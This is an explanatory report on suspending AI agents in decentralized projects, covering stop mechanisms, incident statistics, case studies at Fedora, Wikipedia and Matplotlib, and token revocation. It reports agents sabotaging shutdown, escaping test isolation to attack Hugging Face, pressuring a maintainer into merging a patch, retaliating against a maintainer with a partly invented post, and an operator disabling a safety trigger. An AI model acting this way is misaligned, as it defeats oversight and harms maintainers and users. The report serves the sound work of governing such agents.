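# Who should hold authority to suspend an autonomous agent in decentralized organizations

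## What is a suspension, and who is able to carry one out?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools and accounts, with little human supervision. Agents now edit encyclopedias, file bug reports, submit code and run errands, often in communities that have no single owner. Suspending an agent means stopping it from acting in some place, with the possibility that it will return. An ordinary company can decide fairly easily who may suspend an agent, because the company runs the agent, employs the people who watch it and holds the passwords. In a decentralized organization, those jobs fall to different people, and the members have to agree on which of them can order a suspension.

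The problem varies with the kind of organization. In a volunteer project, such as Wikipedia or the Fedora Linux distribution, contributors share rules and give some of them extra powers. A federation, such as email or the social network Mastodon, is a network of independently run servers that exchange messages under a common protocol. On a shared platform, a single company or group (the host) runs the servers, and many customers or communities (the tenants) use them side by side.

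A holder is anyone entitled to suspend an agent. Suspension is unilateral when any one holder can order it alone. Consensus suspension requires several holders to agree, by vote, by quorum or by talking until nobody objects. Under a threshold rule, k of the n holders must agree before the agent stops. Setting k to 1 makes suspension unilateral, and setting k to n gives every holder a veto.

The power to suspend an agent can fail in two ways. A wrongful suspension stops an agent without good reason, through error or abuse of the power. A late suspension stops a harmful agent only after it has done avoidable damage. Guarding against one failure tends to make the other more likely. For example, requiring a second signature makes a rash order less likely but delays every suspension. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, finds the same two failures in the red stop button beside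 an escalator, which bystanders may press for no reason or fail to press in an emergency.

### What there is to stop

Researchers do not agree on a definition of "agent", but their working tests are similar. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 deployed products, required four properties. The system had to make consequential decisions without continuous user input. It had to pursue high-level goals, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls on its own. It needed write access to a computer, so that it could change things. It also had to handle vague instructions across a range of tasks.

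An agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a program around it, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the "harness". The program feeds the model information, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. When a model is asked to send an email, it only emits a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the email. Perez concludes that because the program is conventional software, people can halt it by conventional means, such as closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces.

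Telling the agent to stop is a much weaker method. Perez reviews an experiment of more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Some did so in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Those trials used staged dilemmas, and a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations put the rate of shutdown resistance nearer 16%. Agents can also obey too readily, which lets people with no authority to suspend them do so anyway. In a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026) that Perez recounts, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrator rights to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's.

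### Pause, block, revocation and ban

"Stopping" an agent can mean several things. A pause halts the agent's run until a person decides what happens next, and the agent keeps all its accounts. A block shuts it out of one place, such as a wiki or server, but lets it act everywhere else. Revocation withdraws the credentials or permissions it acts with, and is the usual way to carry out a suspension. A ban is a block that nobody expects to lift. A ban and a suspension may be carried out in the same way, even by cancelling the same key, but a suspension leaves open the possibility of restoration, the decision to let the agent act again.

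How far a revocation reaches depends on who issued the credential. A project can cancel the access token it gave an agent for its code repository, but not the agent's email account or the paid model access held by the operator, the person or organization that runs the agent and answers for it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "action space" for the tools, permissions and systems an agent can reach. Revocation shrinks that space, but each party can shrink only the part it controls.

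A pause may not stop everything an agent is doing, even though it seems the gentlest and safest option. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions of six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents. The tests used tiny workflows with no AI model, to isolate the framework's behavior, and recorded when each action took effect. Five of the frameworks can require a person's approval before an action (the sixth offers only review afterwards). In all five, when an agent started two actions in the same step and only one needed approval, the framework held that action but let the other go ahead, so the other could finish before the person had read the request. Some actions also took effect after they had been cancelled or had timed out.

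It is less clear how much this matters day to day. When Khan ran live models on unmodified frameworks, an action went through during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This did not happen in more natural test episodes, where the models made their changes one at a time. But a holder who pauses an agent in a hurry cannot tell which kind of run it is.

Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in their survey. They found none for four agents that run autonomously. Some enterprise platforms could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Suspending one agent on such a platform, even for good reason, wrongfully suspends the others too.

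### Four questions and six places

Perez argues that a stop is an institution as much as a device, and breaks it into four dimensions:

- **Technical affordances:** what can anyone actually stop, at what point, how fast and with what side effects?
- **Interruption authority:** who may stop it, under what conditions and over whose objection?
- **Epistemic triggers:** what evidence is enough to justify a stop?
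- **Epistemic standing:** whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or dispute one?

Suppose an agent on a volunteer encyclopedia begins replacing sound citations with invented ones. The site's software lets administrators block the account, which roughly settles the first two questions. The other two are harder. Somebody has to decide where, between one bad citation and forty, an ordinary mistake becomes a pattern. And the person who notices may be a reader with no account, whose complaint goes to a page that no administrator has opened for days.

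The authority to order a suspension does not guarantee the technical means to carry it out as ordered. In June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a method of getting around the models' safeguards as evidence, but Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known. Access returned in stages, and the public model was available worldwide again on July 1.

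Perez identifies six sites at which someone can halt a running agent. The table lists each site and the party that usually controls it. "Operator" here means what the paper calls the deployer.

| Site of the halt | Who usually controls it | Where the halt falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The model, as it generates output | Model provider | Instructions already issued may still run |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Operator | The program may retry, switch tools or find another route |
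| The server that runs the agent's program | Operator or cloud company | Someone can start the program again elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The program keeps going, with tool calls already under way |
| The computing hardware | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls cover buying chips, not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data center | Logs may be lost, and effects elsewhere remain |

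A halt at any of the six sites does not reverse completed actions, such as sent messages, cleared payments and changed database entries. In a footnote, Perez adds a seventh site that came to light in a July 2026 incident, the channel a group of agents used to communicate with one another.

A volunteer project controls only its own side of the interface in the table's second row. It does not run the model, the program or the servers they run on. The operator decides which tools the program may use, but the service on the other side of the interface can also cut off access by blocking an account or cancelling a token. The same July incident shows how much this can achieve. About 1,200 OpenAI agents under test broke out of their isolation and reached the internet, and some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and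 stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A service under attack can therefore act without the operator's help and without knowing who the operator is, but only on its own systems.

The host of a shared platform controls its own interfaces. If tenants run their agents on its machines, it also controls the third row, which gives it much more reach than any volunteer administrator has. In a federation, each server can block an agent from its own system but not from other servers.

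### Entitled, able and aware

The person entitled to stop an agent, the person able to stop it and the person who sees the danger are often three different people. Perez, who regards this as the central difficulty with agents, notes that whoever has the authority may lack the technical means, and whoever is best placed to recognize the danger may have neither. The party that profits from the agent may have every means to stop it but no wish to do so. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. In the encyclopedia example, the administrator is entitled to stop the agent, but only the operator can switch off the program itself.

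Even the agent's own user may be unable to intervene. Researchers sometimes rank agents by the user's role, from hands-on operator to mere observer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes such a scale and notes that a user may have no mechanism for taking control directly. In the legal literature, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt's *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls the wider difficulty the "many hands problem", in which several firms build and deploy an agent and responsibility is divided among them.

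One remedy is to put one party in charge of the whole chain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this role to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that hands out work, when agents cross organizational boundaries or delegate to sub-agents (pass on permission to act). This is sensible advice inside a business with a known supplier. It suits a volunteer project less well, because the operator is usually an outsider, possibly anonymous, who may well be the last to learn of a problem.

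### What the incident record shows

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms, to count how often harmful AI systems get stopped, and by whom. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules and had two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. The coding covered three main questions about each case: whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. After Perez dropped the cases in which AI was incidental, 1,213 remained.

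In 972 of those incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a product after the harm is complete does not count as stopping the system, and neither does a court ruling years later. The remaining 241 incidents break down as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
| An administrative or executive order | 58 | 24% |
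| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic technical cutoff inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Harmful systems were usually halted by an organization that had the authority to act and an occasion to use it, and least often by a built-in kill switch.

Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models that coded the incidents agreed on whether AI was central in 91% of cases, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Perez also re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and overruled them in five. The 80% finding, which is separate from the 80% agreement rate, still seems reliable. It is 82.6% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, and rises to about 86% if the disputed cases are decided the other way. The feasibility results deserve more caution, since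 the models agreed least on them.

A larger limitation is that the database contains few relevant cases. Only 120 of the 1,213 incidents involved agentic systems, a category that includes driverless cars and patrolling robots. The typical entry is a deepfake, a defamatory chatbot or a biased risk score. Hardly any of the incidents happened in a decentralized organization, and the coding scheme has no separate category for a community that votes to block an agent. A suspension that worked without attracting attention would probably never reach the database. The study is good evidence that institutions do most of the stopping, but it provides little evidence of how often a wiki's administrators catch a bad agent in time.

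### What was missing

Perez also examined why the 972 incidents without a stop had none. Stopping was possible in principle in all of them. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, something needed for a stop was missing, which was the authority to order or perform it in 506 incidents and the technology in 126.

Authority appears to be the main problem in those numbers largely because of a coding rule. Under the study's instructions, harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms counted as gaps in authority because a legal duty to remove the content was missing. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Among agentic systems, by contrast, 30 cases lacked the technology and only five lacked the authority. Of those 30, 23 involved vehicles or robots and six involved software agents. Six cases are too few to support a general rule about agents that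 edit text and submit code, and a project with a working block button already has some of the capacity that those cases lacked.

The 340 unused stops may be more informative for a decentralized organization, because they are cases of a familiar situation in which someone could have acted and did not. The two models disagreed most about whether a stop was "available but unused" or "possible but absent", doing so in 273 of the 972 cases. This is understandable, because an operator may be able to switch off its own agent when no one has the authority to make it do so. The stop is then available only to the operator.

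Perez proposes "plural interruptibility", which spreads the power to stop an agent over several sites. Each party that controls a site would have to keep a working means of halting the agent there, and use it when ordered. Those with the authority to order a halt could be different from those technically able to carry it out, as long as a binding duty connected them. The parties would agree on an interruption plan before the agent went into service. An emergency order to the companies that supply the infrastructure would specify the activity to stop, the reasons for stopping it and the conditions for restoration. It would spare other users as far as possible and lapse after a short period unless someone showed a fresh need for it. Those affected could seek prompt review.

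Perez acknowledges that spreading the power has drawbacks. Each additional holder is another person an impostor could imitate, so each site needs a way to check who is giving the order and whether that person is authorized to give it. This check has to run outside the agent, and the agent should not be able to decide whether an order binds it or disable the mechanism that enforces the order. Partial halts at several sites also need to be coordinated, or the agent will keep operating through any site that is still open.

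The proposal fits decentralized organizations least well where it assumes a public agency that can give orders to companies. A volunteer project can write an interruption plan, appoint several holders and put an expiry date on each suspension, but it cannot compel a model provider on another continent or an operator who does not answer email. Perez's example of a stop without central authority is the effort to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together voluntarily, and one participant said afterwards that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because they would have quit.

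## How have volunteer projects stopped AI agents so far?

In the first half of 2026, three well-known volunteer projects each had to deal with an uninvited AI agent. One altered bug reports at Fedora, another wrote articles for Wikipedia, and a third submitted code to Matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs in the programming language Python. Each time, one person decided how to respond, apparently without a vote. Where the dates are good enough to measure the delay, most of it came before anyone noticed a problem.

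### Fedora

Fedora builds its operating system out of programs that other, "upstream" projects write. Users report faults in Fedora's versions on a tracker called Bugzilla. Each report has an assignee, who should be able to fix the fault in Fedora itself. Many contributors can edit any report. According to a post on Fedora's mailing list, packagers and testing team members get that right automatically through a group called "fedorabugs", whose administrators can give it to others. Another post on the list put the group's membership above 2,300 and said that the rights were "more or less given out like candy" and that this had never really caused trouble.

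One account with these rights, "nathan95", belonged to Nathan Giovannini, an occasional contributor active on the tracker since at least 2016. Adam Williamson of Fedora's quality assurance team later reviewed everything the account had done on Bugzilla in 2026 and posted the results to Fedora's developer list. He dated the first suspicious act, an unexplained change to a bug's severity and priority, to April 7, but wrote in the next sentence that the account's last activity before April 27 had been in January. The dates conflict, and one is probably a typo. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), from the Linux news site LWN, gives April 7. On May 12 the account assigned itself a bug that it had no power to fix, and it then did the same with dozens more.

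The agent behind the account also closed bugs too early, as soon as it had sent a fix upstream or an upstream project had accepted one. It closed others as "not a bug" in packages it had nothing to do with. Some of its comments just repeated the original report. In one comment, it declared that a fault was a firmware problem and told the user to install a driver, which Williamson considered difficult and possibly harmful advice.

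The most serious damage was to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. The agent used a GitHub account to submit a patch that supposedly fixed a failed installation. According to LWN, the patch preserved a kernel option that seemed to have nothing to do with the failure. An Anaconda maintainer objected, and the agent replied with one generated justification after another. These "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix", according to Williamson.

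Yanko Kaneti first spotted the agent's activity, according to *The Real Risk Isn't Rogue AI. It's Plausible AI*, a blog post by grith, a company that sells security software for agents. Williamson wrote to Giovannini at 10:49 a.m. Pacific time on May 27, copying in two of Fedora's mailing lists. This first message thanked Giovannini for trying to help and, without suspending anything, suggested making the agent "substantially less autonomous" by having a person review its actions before it reassigned bugs, changed their status or posted confident advice.

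That was a reasonable request if Giovannini was the operator. But by 12:15 Williamson had received a private reply in which Giovannini denied running the agent and blamed stolen credentials. A few minutes later, a public message said that Giovannini had regained control of the accounts and would mark anything personally verified with the invented word "NATCIOS". It also named a new official GitHub account.

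Williamson found this hard to believe. The new GitHub account was an hour old, and the two emails did not read like Giovannini's earlier ones and had different technical headers. At 13:08 Williamson set out three possible explanations:

- Someone had stolen the credentials, and Giovannini now had them back.
- There had been no theft, and Giovannini had controlled the accounts and the agent all along.
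- An attacker still controlled the accounts and the email address, and was writing the replies.

Williamson did not feel qualified to choose among them and asked for help with the security side. Two weeks later, LWN still called the motive a mystery.

Kevin Fenzi removed nathan95 from all its groups, which should have ended its ability to reassign or close bugs. LWN does not say when this happened, but it must have been between Williamson's first message on May 27 and LWN's article of June 10.

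Fenzi's authority seems to have come with the job. Grith's post describes Fenzi as Fedora's infrastructure lead, and a separate LWN article identifies Fenzi as a member of FESCo, the committee that steers Fedora's engineering. LWN presents the removal as Fenzi's own act and cites no committee decision. Infrastructure administrators routinely edit group memberships. In a 2022 ticket on Pagure, then Fedora's code-hosting site, one of them used a short script to remove a batch of inactive contributors from a group. In another case, somebody used a Fedora account to send people invitations to pornographic channels, and the request to disable it (Red Hat's *FAS dumpy is spamming folks on matrix*) went into the ordinary ticket queue.

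There were fewer written rules, at least in the past. In December 2020, Fenzi told Fedora's mailing list that there was no process for removing packagers' privileges when their accounts were disabled. Nobody seems to have objected to Fenzi's action, but such informality can cause harm. FESCo's removal of one packager's rights in 2024 led to a dispute that ended only when the Fedora Council overturned the removal, as Matthew Miller announced in May 2025.

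There was little to object to in the removal because it made sense under all three of Williamson's explanations. An attacker or a careless operator should not have had the rights. An innocent Giovannini would have temporarily lost the ability to edit other people's bug reports, a small loss while people were still working out who was writing the emails. Fedora could therefore suspend the account before settling who controlled it. Deciding whether to restore the rights would be much harder without knowing that.

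Williamson had corrected the affected bug reports before the 13:08 message, but fixing the installer, Anaconda, took longer. On May 28, Anaconda developer Martin Kolman told Fedora's list that the team had reverted the patch. When another contributor asked whether any of the agent's code had reached users, Kolman checked and found that two of its submissions had gone out in Anaconda 45.5 on May 26. He proposed withdrawing that build as a precaution. The corrected version, 45.6, came out on June 2, according to grith and to The Context's *An AI Agent Ran Amok in Fedora* (2026).

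The faulty release came out one day before the discovery. It is a small but clear example of late suspension, because the code would not have shipped if someone had recognized the agent before the maintainer merged its patch. The harm was probably slight. Williamson found nothing that looked outright malicious, and most of the people who received the May build were probably testers. The Context calls 45.5 a stable release, but Anaconda's version numbers follow Fedora's, and *From November 09 to November 15* (Bompard, 2026) reports that in mid-November Fedora was still tidying up after the release of version 45.

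Kolman was more worried about the pattern of a new contributor making harmless changes and gradually becoming familiar. Kolman pointed out that the early stages of an attack like the one on XZ could look just like this. In that attack, which came to light in 2024, someone spent about two years earning the trust of a small project before planting a backdoor in its widely used compression software.

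Fenzi's action affected only the agent's permissions within Fedora. Williamson had linked the agent to two accounts on GitHub and one on the code-hosting site of KDE, a desktop software project, and planned to report all three. One of the GitHub accounts has since disappeared, and because GitHub now labels its old comments "ghost", LWN judged it difficult or impossible to reconstruct everything the agent had done there. The other GitHub account was still active when LWN published its article and had submitted code to two further projects, one of which helps users of the LXQt desktop run administrative tools with extra privileges. Fedora could not block these submissions, so Williamson posted warnings on them and left the decision to the projects' maintainers.

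### Wikipedia

Wikipedia has used automated editors, or bots, for most of its history, and it makes them much harder to start than to stop. A bot's operator first describes its task in a public request. Other editors can comment, and members of the Bot Approvals Group, who are volunteers with experience of bots, review the plan and usually ask for a short trial before approving it. Any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions, strays beyond its approved task, or lacks approval, without needing a colleague's agreement. Administrators are volunteers chosen by other editors, and the community can take away their rights.

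The AI agent TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026, according to *TomWikiAssist*, an article in the newsletter The Wikipedian. It worked on topics around AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several articles. The agent listed three of them, "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight", on a blog quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. Volunteers who patrol new articles recognized the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on March 6.

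The agent soon replied that it was an AI. It ran on Anthropic's Claude model through OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. An editor then posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped posting. Another editor blocked the account.

This block predates Wikipedia's current guideline on language models, which bars text they generate from both new and existing articles. Editors adopted that guideline on March 20, about two weeks after the patrollers flagged the account. The rule it replaced only prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). According to the Wikipedian, that older rule was the main one the agent had broken.

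This order of events meant that an administrator could act before the community had finished writing its policy. But much depended on what this agent did. If TomWikiAssist had only added paragraphs to existing articles, the old rule would not have covered it, and an administrator would have had to rely on the rules for bots. Editors disagreed about how well those rules fitted. Some thought that the ban on "bot-like editing" already applied to AI agents. Others replied that the older rules were aimed at great speed or volume, whereas an agent can edit at a human pace, as this one did.

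Less than a week after blocking the account, the administrator returned to its talk page and asked what the agent had been for, in case it was still running. Blocked accounts can normally still edit their own talk page. A day later the agent answered at length and named a person as its operator. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing an editor's identity, and nobody could tell whether the name was correct.

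Another editor posted the special string again. This time it had no effect, and the agent wrote a complaint about the editor's conduct, citing three Wikipedia policies. The agent said that "clanker", the editor's word for it, was a slur. It called the string a form of harassment because the string interfered with its ability to take part in the discussion, and it described requests for its operator's identity as an attack on a private person. The block kept the agent from filing the complaint at the noticeboard where Wikipedia handles such disputes, so it asked any uninvolved editor to file it. The agent then lost access to its talk page as well.

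In a blog post, the agent accepted that the block was "fair" but portrayed the editors who had questioned it as hostile and left out its own complaint. It also posted about the dispute on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. These posts changed nothing on Wikipedia. The Wikipedian observes that the agent had caused more drama on its talk page than damage to the encyclopedia.

The special string gave editors a crude way to suspend the agent, a power Wikipedia had never granted to anyone. Any editor could paste it without being elected, and no rule governed when to use it. It also worked only as long as the operator allowed it to. The editor named in the complaint searched the agent's public code and found that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. Wikipedia's own servers enforced the block, so it did not depend on the operator.

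That code change is almost the only evidence of the operator's view. It suggests that the operator knew about the string and wanted the agent to keep going, but it does not show whether the operator approved of the articles or the complaint. The Wikipedian contacted someone it believed to be the operator but had received no reply when it published. Some editors wondered whether a person was pretending to be an agent. One replied that this would not change how Wikipedia should proceed. Fedora was in much the same position two months later.

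On March 19, editors reported another suspected agent, "HermeneuticMind". It had ignored warnings and had been making AI-generated edits to a range of articles through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from home internet connections. An administrator blocked it too, and it did not dispute the block.

### Matplotlib

In the earliest case, in February, Matplotlib did the least to suspend an agent. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the library, describes it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). Matplotlib has around 130 million downloads a month, and coding agents had brought it a surge of poor submissions. Its maintainers had responded by requiring a person to be involved in any new code and able to show that they understand it.

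An agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make the library faster. Shambaugh closed the submission, which was routine under the policy. This was much milder than a block because it rejected only one piece of work. The agent kept its GitHub account and could have submitted something else.

Instead it published a post about Shambaugh on its own website, dated February 11. The post claimed that Shambaugh had rejected the code out of prejudice and insecurity, and was defending a "little fiefdom". To support this, the agent had looked through Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and searched the internet for personal information. Some of the details were invented. A further post drew lessons from the episode, among them that research into a contributor's history could serve as a weapon. Shambaugh thought it most likely that no person had told the agent to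 write any of this, but nobody then knew who the operator was. (The operator later came forward.)

Three parties could each have stopped part of what the agent was doing.

| Party | What it could stop | What it could not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib's maintainers | Submissions and comments in their own code repository | The website, and submissions to other projects |
| GitHub | The agent's GitHub account and its website, which GitHub hosted | The program, which could open accounts elsewhere |
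| The operator | The program, and with it all further posts | Copies of the posts that other people had already saved |

Shambaugh wrote that no central actor could shut such agents down, since they run on free software on hundreds of thousands of personal computers and use a mix of commercial and open models. That is true of the software, but GitHub could have limited the harm, because both the submission and the attack went through its site, where it can disable accounts and remove pages. If the agent was using a commercial model, the company selling access could have cut it off too, if it could identify the customer responsible. Matplotlib could only ask these companies to act.

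Matplotlib's maintainers had full authority over the code submission, but by the end it was the least important part of the dispute. One person closed it in a moment, which protected the code. The attack on Shambaugh's reputation appeared on a site Matplotlib did not control, so a broader block in its repository would not have stopped the attack either.

The agent's choice of target may be relevant to how projects divide the power to suspend. It wrote about Shambaugh, whose name was on the decision, rather than about the policy Matplotlib had agreed on. TomWikiAssist also complained about an individual editor. A project could expose its maintainers less by announcing such decisions in a team's name, even if the team doesn't vote on each one.

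### Noticing and agreeing

The table sets the three incidents side by side.

| Stage | Fedora | Wikipedia | Matplotlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bad act | Unexplained bug changes in April; first reassigned bug on May 12 | AI-written articles, first week of March | Code submitted against the policy, February |
| First notice | Kaneti, then Williamson, May 27 | Volunteer patrollers, March 6 | Shambaugh, on seeing the submission |
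| Decision | Fenzi, apparently alone | One administrator | Shambaugh, under the project's policy |
| Execution | Fenzi removed the account from its groups, by June 10 | The same administrator blocked the account, soon after March 6 | Shambaugh closed the submission |
| Clean-up | Williamson corrected the bugs; the Anaconda team reverted the code, with a new release on June 2 | Editors turned "Long Bets" into a redirect | No code to remove; the posts were outside the project's control |

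Fedora's incident has the best-documented dates. Fifteen days passed between the first reassigned bug and the discovery, or 50 days if the trouble began on April 7. Within two and a half hours of Williamson's first message, Fedora had a list of suspect accounts and a review of the Bugzilla activity. The Anaconda team had reverted the patch by the next day. Fenzi also removed the account from its groups, but it is unclear whether this happened within hours or considerably later. Nothing in the record suggests that Fedora spent this time trying to reach agreement.

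If Fedora had required a second person to approve suspending the account, Fenzi could probably have found one that afternoon. Within four hours of Williamson's first message, two other contributors had told the list that the Anaconda team should revert the patch, although they were discussing the code and not the account. A vote of a full committee might have taken longer.

At Fedora, the slow part was recognizing that an agent was at work. Many contributors had seen its work before May 27. The Anaconda team had spent a lot of time reviewing its submissions, believing they came from an eager newcomer. Kolman recalled that after a while the replies seemed "a bit weird, but still plausible". The reassigned bugs were spread over many packages, so a maintainer who saw only one of them would have had little reason for alarm. The pattern became obvious when Williamson looked at the account's whole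 history.

Grith's post estimates that a maintainer can dismiss obvious nonsense in thirty seconds but needs thirty to sixty minutes to properly reject a plausible but wrong patch. The company has a product to sell and gives no data for these figures, but they fit Kolman's description. The Context concludes that luck and one person's vigilance, not the project's procedures, caught the agent at Fedora. It also describes a maintainer who forbids all AI-assisted contributions and admits that the ban works mainly by keeping submissions few enough to allow a long conversation with each contributor.

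Wikipedia's volunteers noticed the agent on their site within days, helped by their routine review of every new article and a detailed guide to the signs of AI writing. Fedora had no comparable patrol for changes to bug reports. This suggests that regularly checking the right activity could save a project more time than changing who may order a suspension.

Three cases are far too few to establish that. They are also unrepresentative, because each became known after somebody caught the agent. They leave out agents that are still editing unnoticed, which would make the delays look longer, and agents that a maintainer blocked within minutes without press coverage, which would make them look shorter. All three projects are large and have experienced people watching. In a small project, contributors might know exactly what was wrong but have nobody who could act while the only maintainer was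 on holiday.

The cases provide even less evidence on whether one person or several should decide. One person acted in each case, so there is no suspension by consensus for comparison. Each decision also looks justified in hindsight, so the cases cannot show how often a person with sole authority wrongly stops an agent. It would take a thousand justified blocks to usefully estimate the rate of a rare mistake, and mistaken blocks are less likely to make the news.

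The projects did spend a long time trying to agree on general rules. Wikipedia's editors had been discussing their defenses against AI agents since mid-February, in a thread that grew to more than 140 comments from over 36 people. More than 40 people took part in the discussion that produced the March guideline. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed it, told Adair that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and do far more damage than a human editor. While these discussions continued, a single administrator could deal with TomWikiAssist under existing rules.

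Fedora already had a policy on AI-assisted contributions when its incident began. According to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*, the policy holds the human contributor fully accountable and requires openness about the use of AI. The article argues that the policy could not apply here because the agent was working through a stolen account. That is correct only if Giovannini's story is true, and Fedora never established whether it was. Either way, a rule that relies on an accountable person helps little when nobody knows who that person is.

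The incident instead revived an old argument about two-factor login, which requires a code or a physical key as well as a password. Daniel Berrangé, a Red Hat engineer, reminded the list on June 11 that Fedora had last discussed making it compulsory after the XZ attack two years earlier. The only result had been a recommendation for "proven packagers", who can change almost any package. Fabio Valentini pointed out that the agent had acted on Bugzilla and GitHub, which have separate accounts, so a stricter Fedora login might not have stopped it. Michael Catanzaro wanted the software to work properly before anyone had to use it. Williamson had come to think that Fedora should require two-factor login even if the experience was bad, because the improvements had not come after years of waiting. Another contributor recalled that when Fedora last considered the idea, some proven packagers had said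 they would leave rather than comply.

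## What has to be switched off for a suspension to hold?

Kevin Fenzi removed nathan95 from its Fedora groups, which alone should have ended the agent's power to reassign bugs. Many agents are harder to stop because they have several ways to act. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that an agent's work can continue after the program that started it has stopped, through tasks running on other services, credentials given to helpers, timers and queued messages.

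Suppose an agent helps to maintain a volunteer project's website. It has an account, a token that lets it edit pages, two sub-agents that check links, and an announcement queued for midnight. After a holder orders its suspension, five things have to happen:

1. The project blocks the account, so that the agent cannot log in or obtain new credentials.
2. The agent's existing tokens stop working, either because someone withdraws them or because they expire.
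3. The sub-agents lose the permissions that the agent passed to them.
4. Someone cancels the work that is running or waiting, including the announcement.
5. People repair what the agent has already done.

A holder who takes only the first step may see a blocked account in the afternoon and a new announcement at midnight.

Blocking an account should not mean deleting it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording each agent as registered, active, suspended or retired, so that withdrawing its permissions leaves its history intact. Otherwise the record may be lost, as happened with one of the Fedora agent's GitHub accounts.

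### Waiting for a token to expire

An access token is a string of characters that a program presents to a service instead of a password. The service can check the token with the issuer every time, or it can check only the token's signature and expiry time. The second method is faster and works when the issuer is offline, but a withdrawn token keeps working until it expires.

Suppose the website agent receives a 60-minute token at 14:00, and a holder suspends the agent a few seconds later. If the site does not check whether the token has been withdrawn, the agent can keep editing until 15:00. At one edit every ten seconds, it could make about 360 more. The maximum number of actions after a suspension is the agent's rate of action multiplied by the time left on the token. If the suspension comes at a random point during the 60 minutes, the token has 30 minutes left on average.

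A five-minute token would cut the maximum to 30 edits. But the agent would have to renew it twelve times an hour, and an outage at the issuer would soon stop an agent that had done nothing wrong. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, accepts this tradeoff, preferring tokens that last less than an hour to a separate system for withdrawing them. It gives short-lived sub-agents tokens that typically last minutes.

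Letting an agent's access expire helps only if the agent cannot renew it. Under OAuth, a common standard for granting programs access, a program may also hold a longer-lived "refresh token" that it exchanges for new access tokens. Cancelling only the access token then achieves little. A draft of the OAuth revocation standard, edited by Lodderstedt, recommends that when a server cancels a refresh token, it also cancel the access tokens based on the same grant, if it can.

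### Sending out a notice

The faster method is to withdraw the token and notify every service that might accept it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) gave programs a standard way to request this, but it was designed for the program that uses the token, so it helps little when somebody else wants that program stopped. A newer draft, *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), would let a security tool or an outside login provider make the request. It covers all of a user's tokens, so a person who shares an account with an agent would also have to log in again.

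Cancelling a token at the issuer is not enough to suspend an agent. *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026) notes that services need separate evidence of the withdrawal before they can reject a token that has not expired. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a system in which a withdrawal at the login provider automatically triggers the destruction of the agent's keys. But notices take time to arrive, and *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) found in a simulated bank that agents kept operating during the delay.

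Some notices withdrawing an agent's permission never arrive. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) set up eight gateways, which are programs that check an agent's permission before passing its request to a tool. A login server sent each withdrawal notice to two receivers, and each receiver passed it on to four gateways. They then cut the connection between the second receiver and its gateways.

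The second receiver still acknowledged the notice and stored it, so delivery looked successful to the sender. Of the 225 requests, 112 were assigned to its four gateways, which let them all through. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of machines. When the experimenters restored the connection, the gateways blocked every request.

The failure rate of 49.78% reflects how the experimenters divided the requests, and does not estimate how often notices go missing in practice. The useful finding is that the sender's records looked identical whether the suspension had worked or not. Liu and colleagues therefore split a withdrawal into six stages:

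- The issuer records it.
- The issuer queues a notice.
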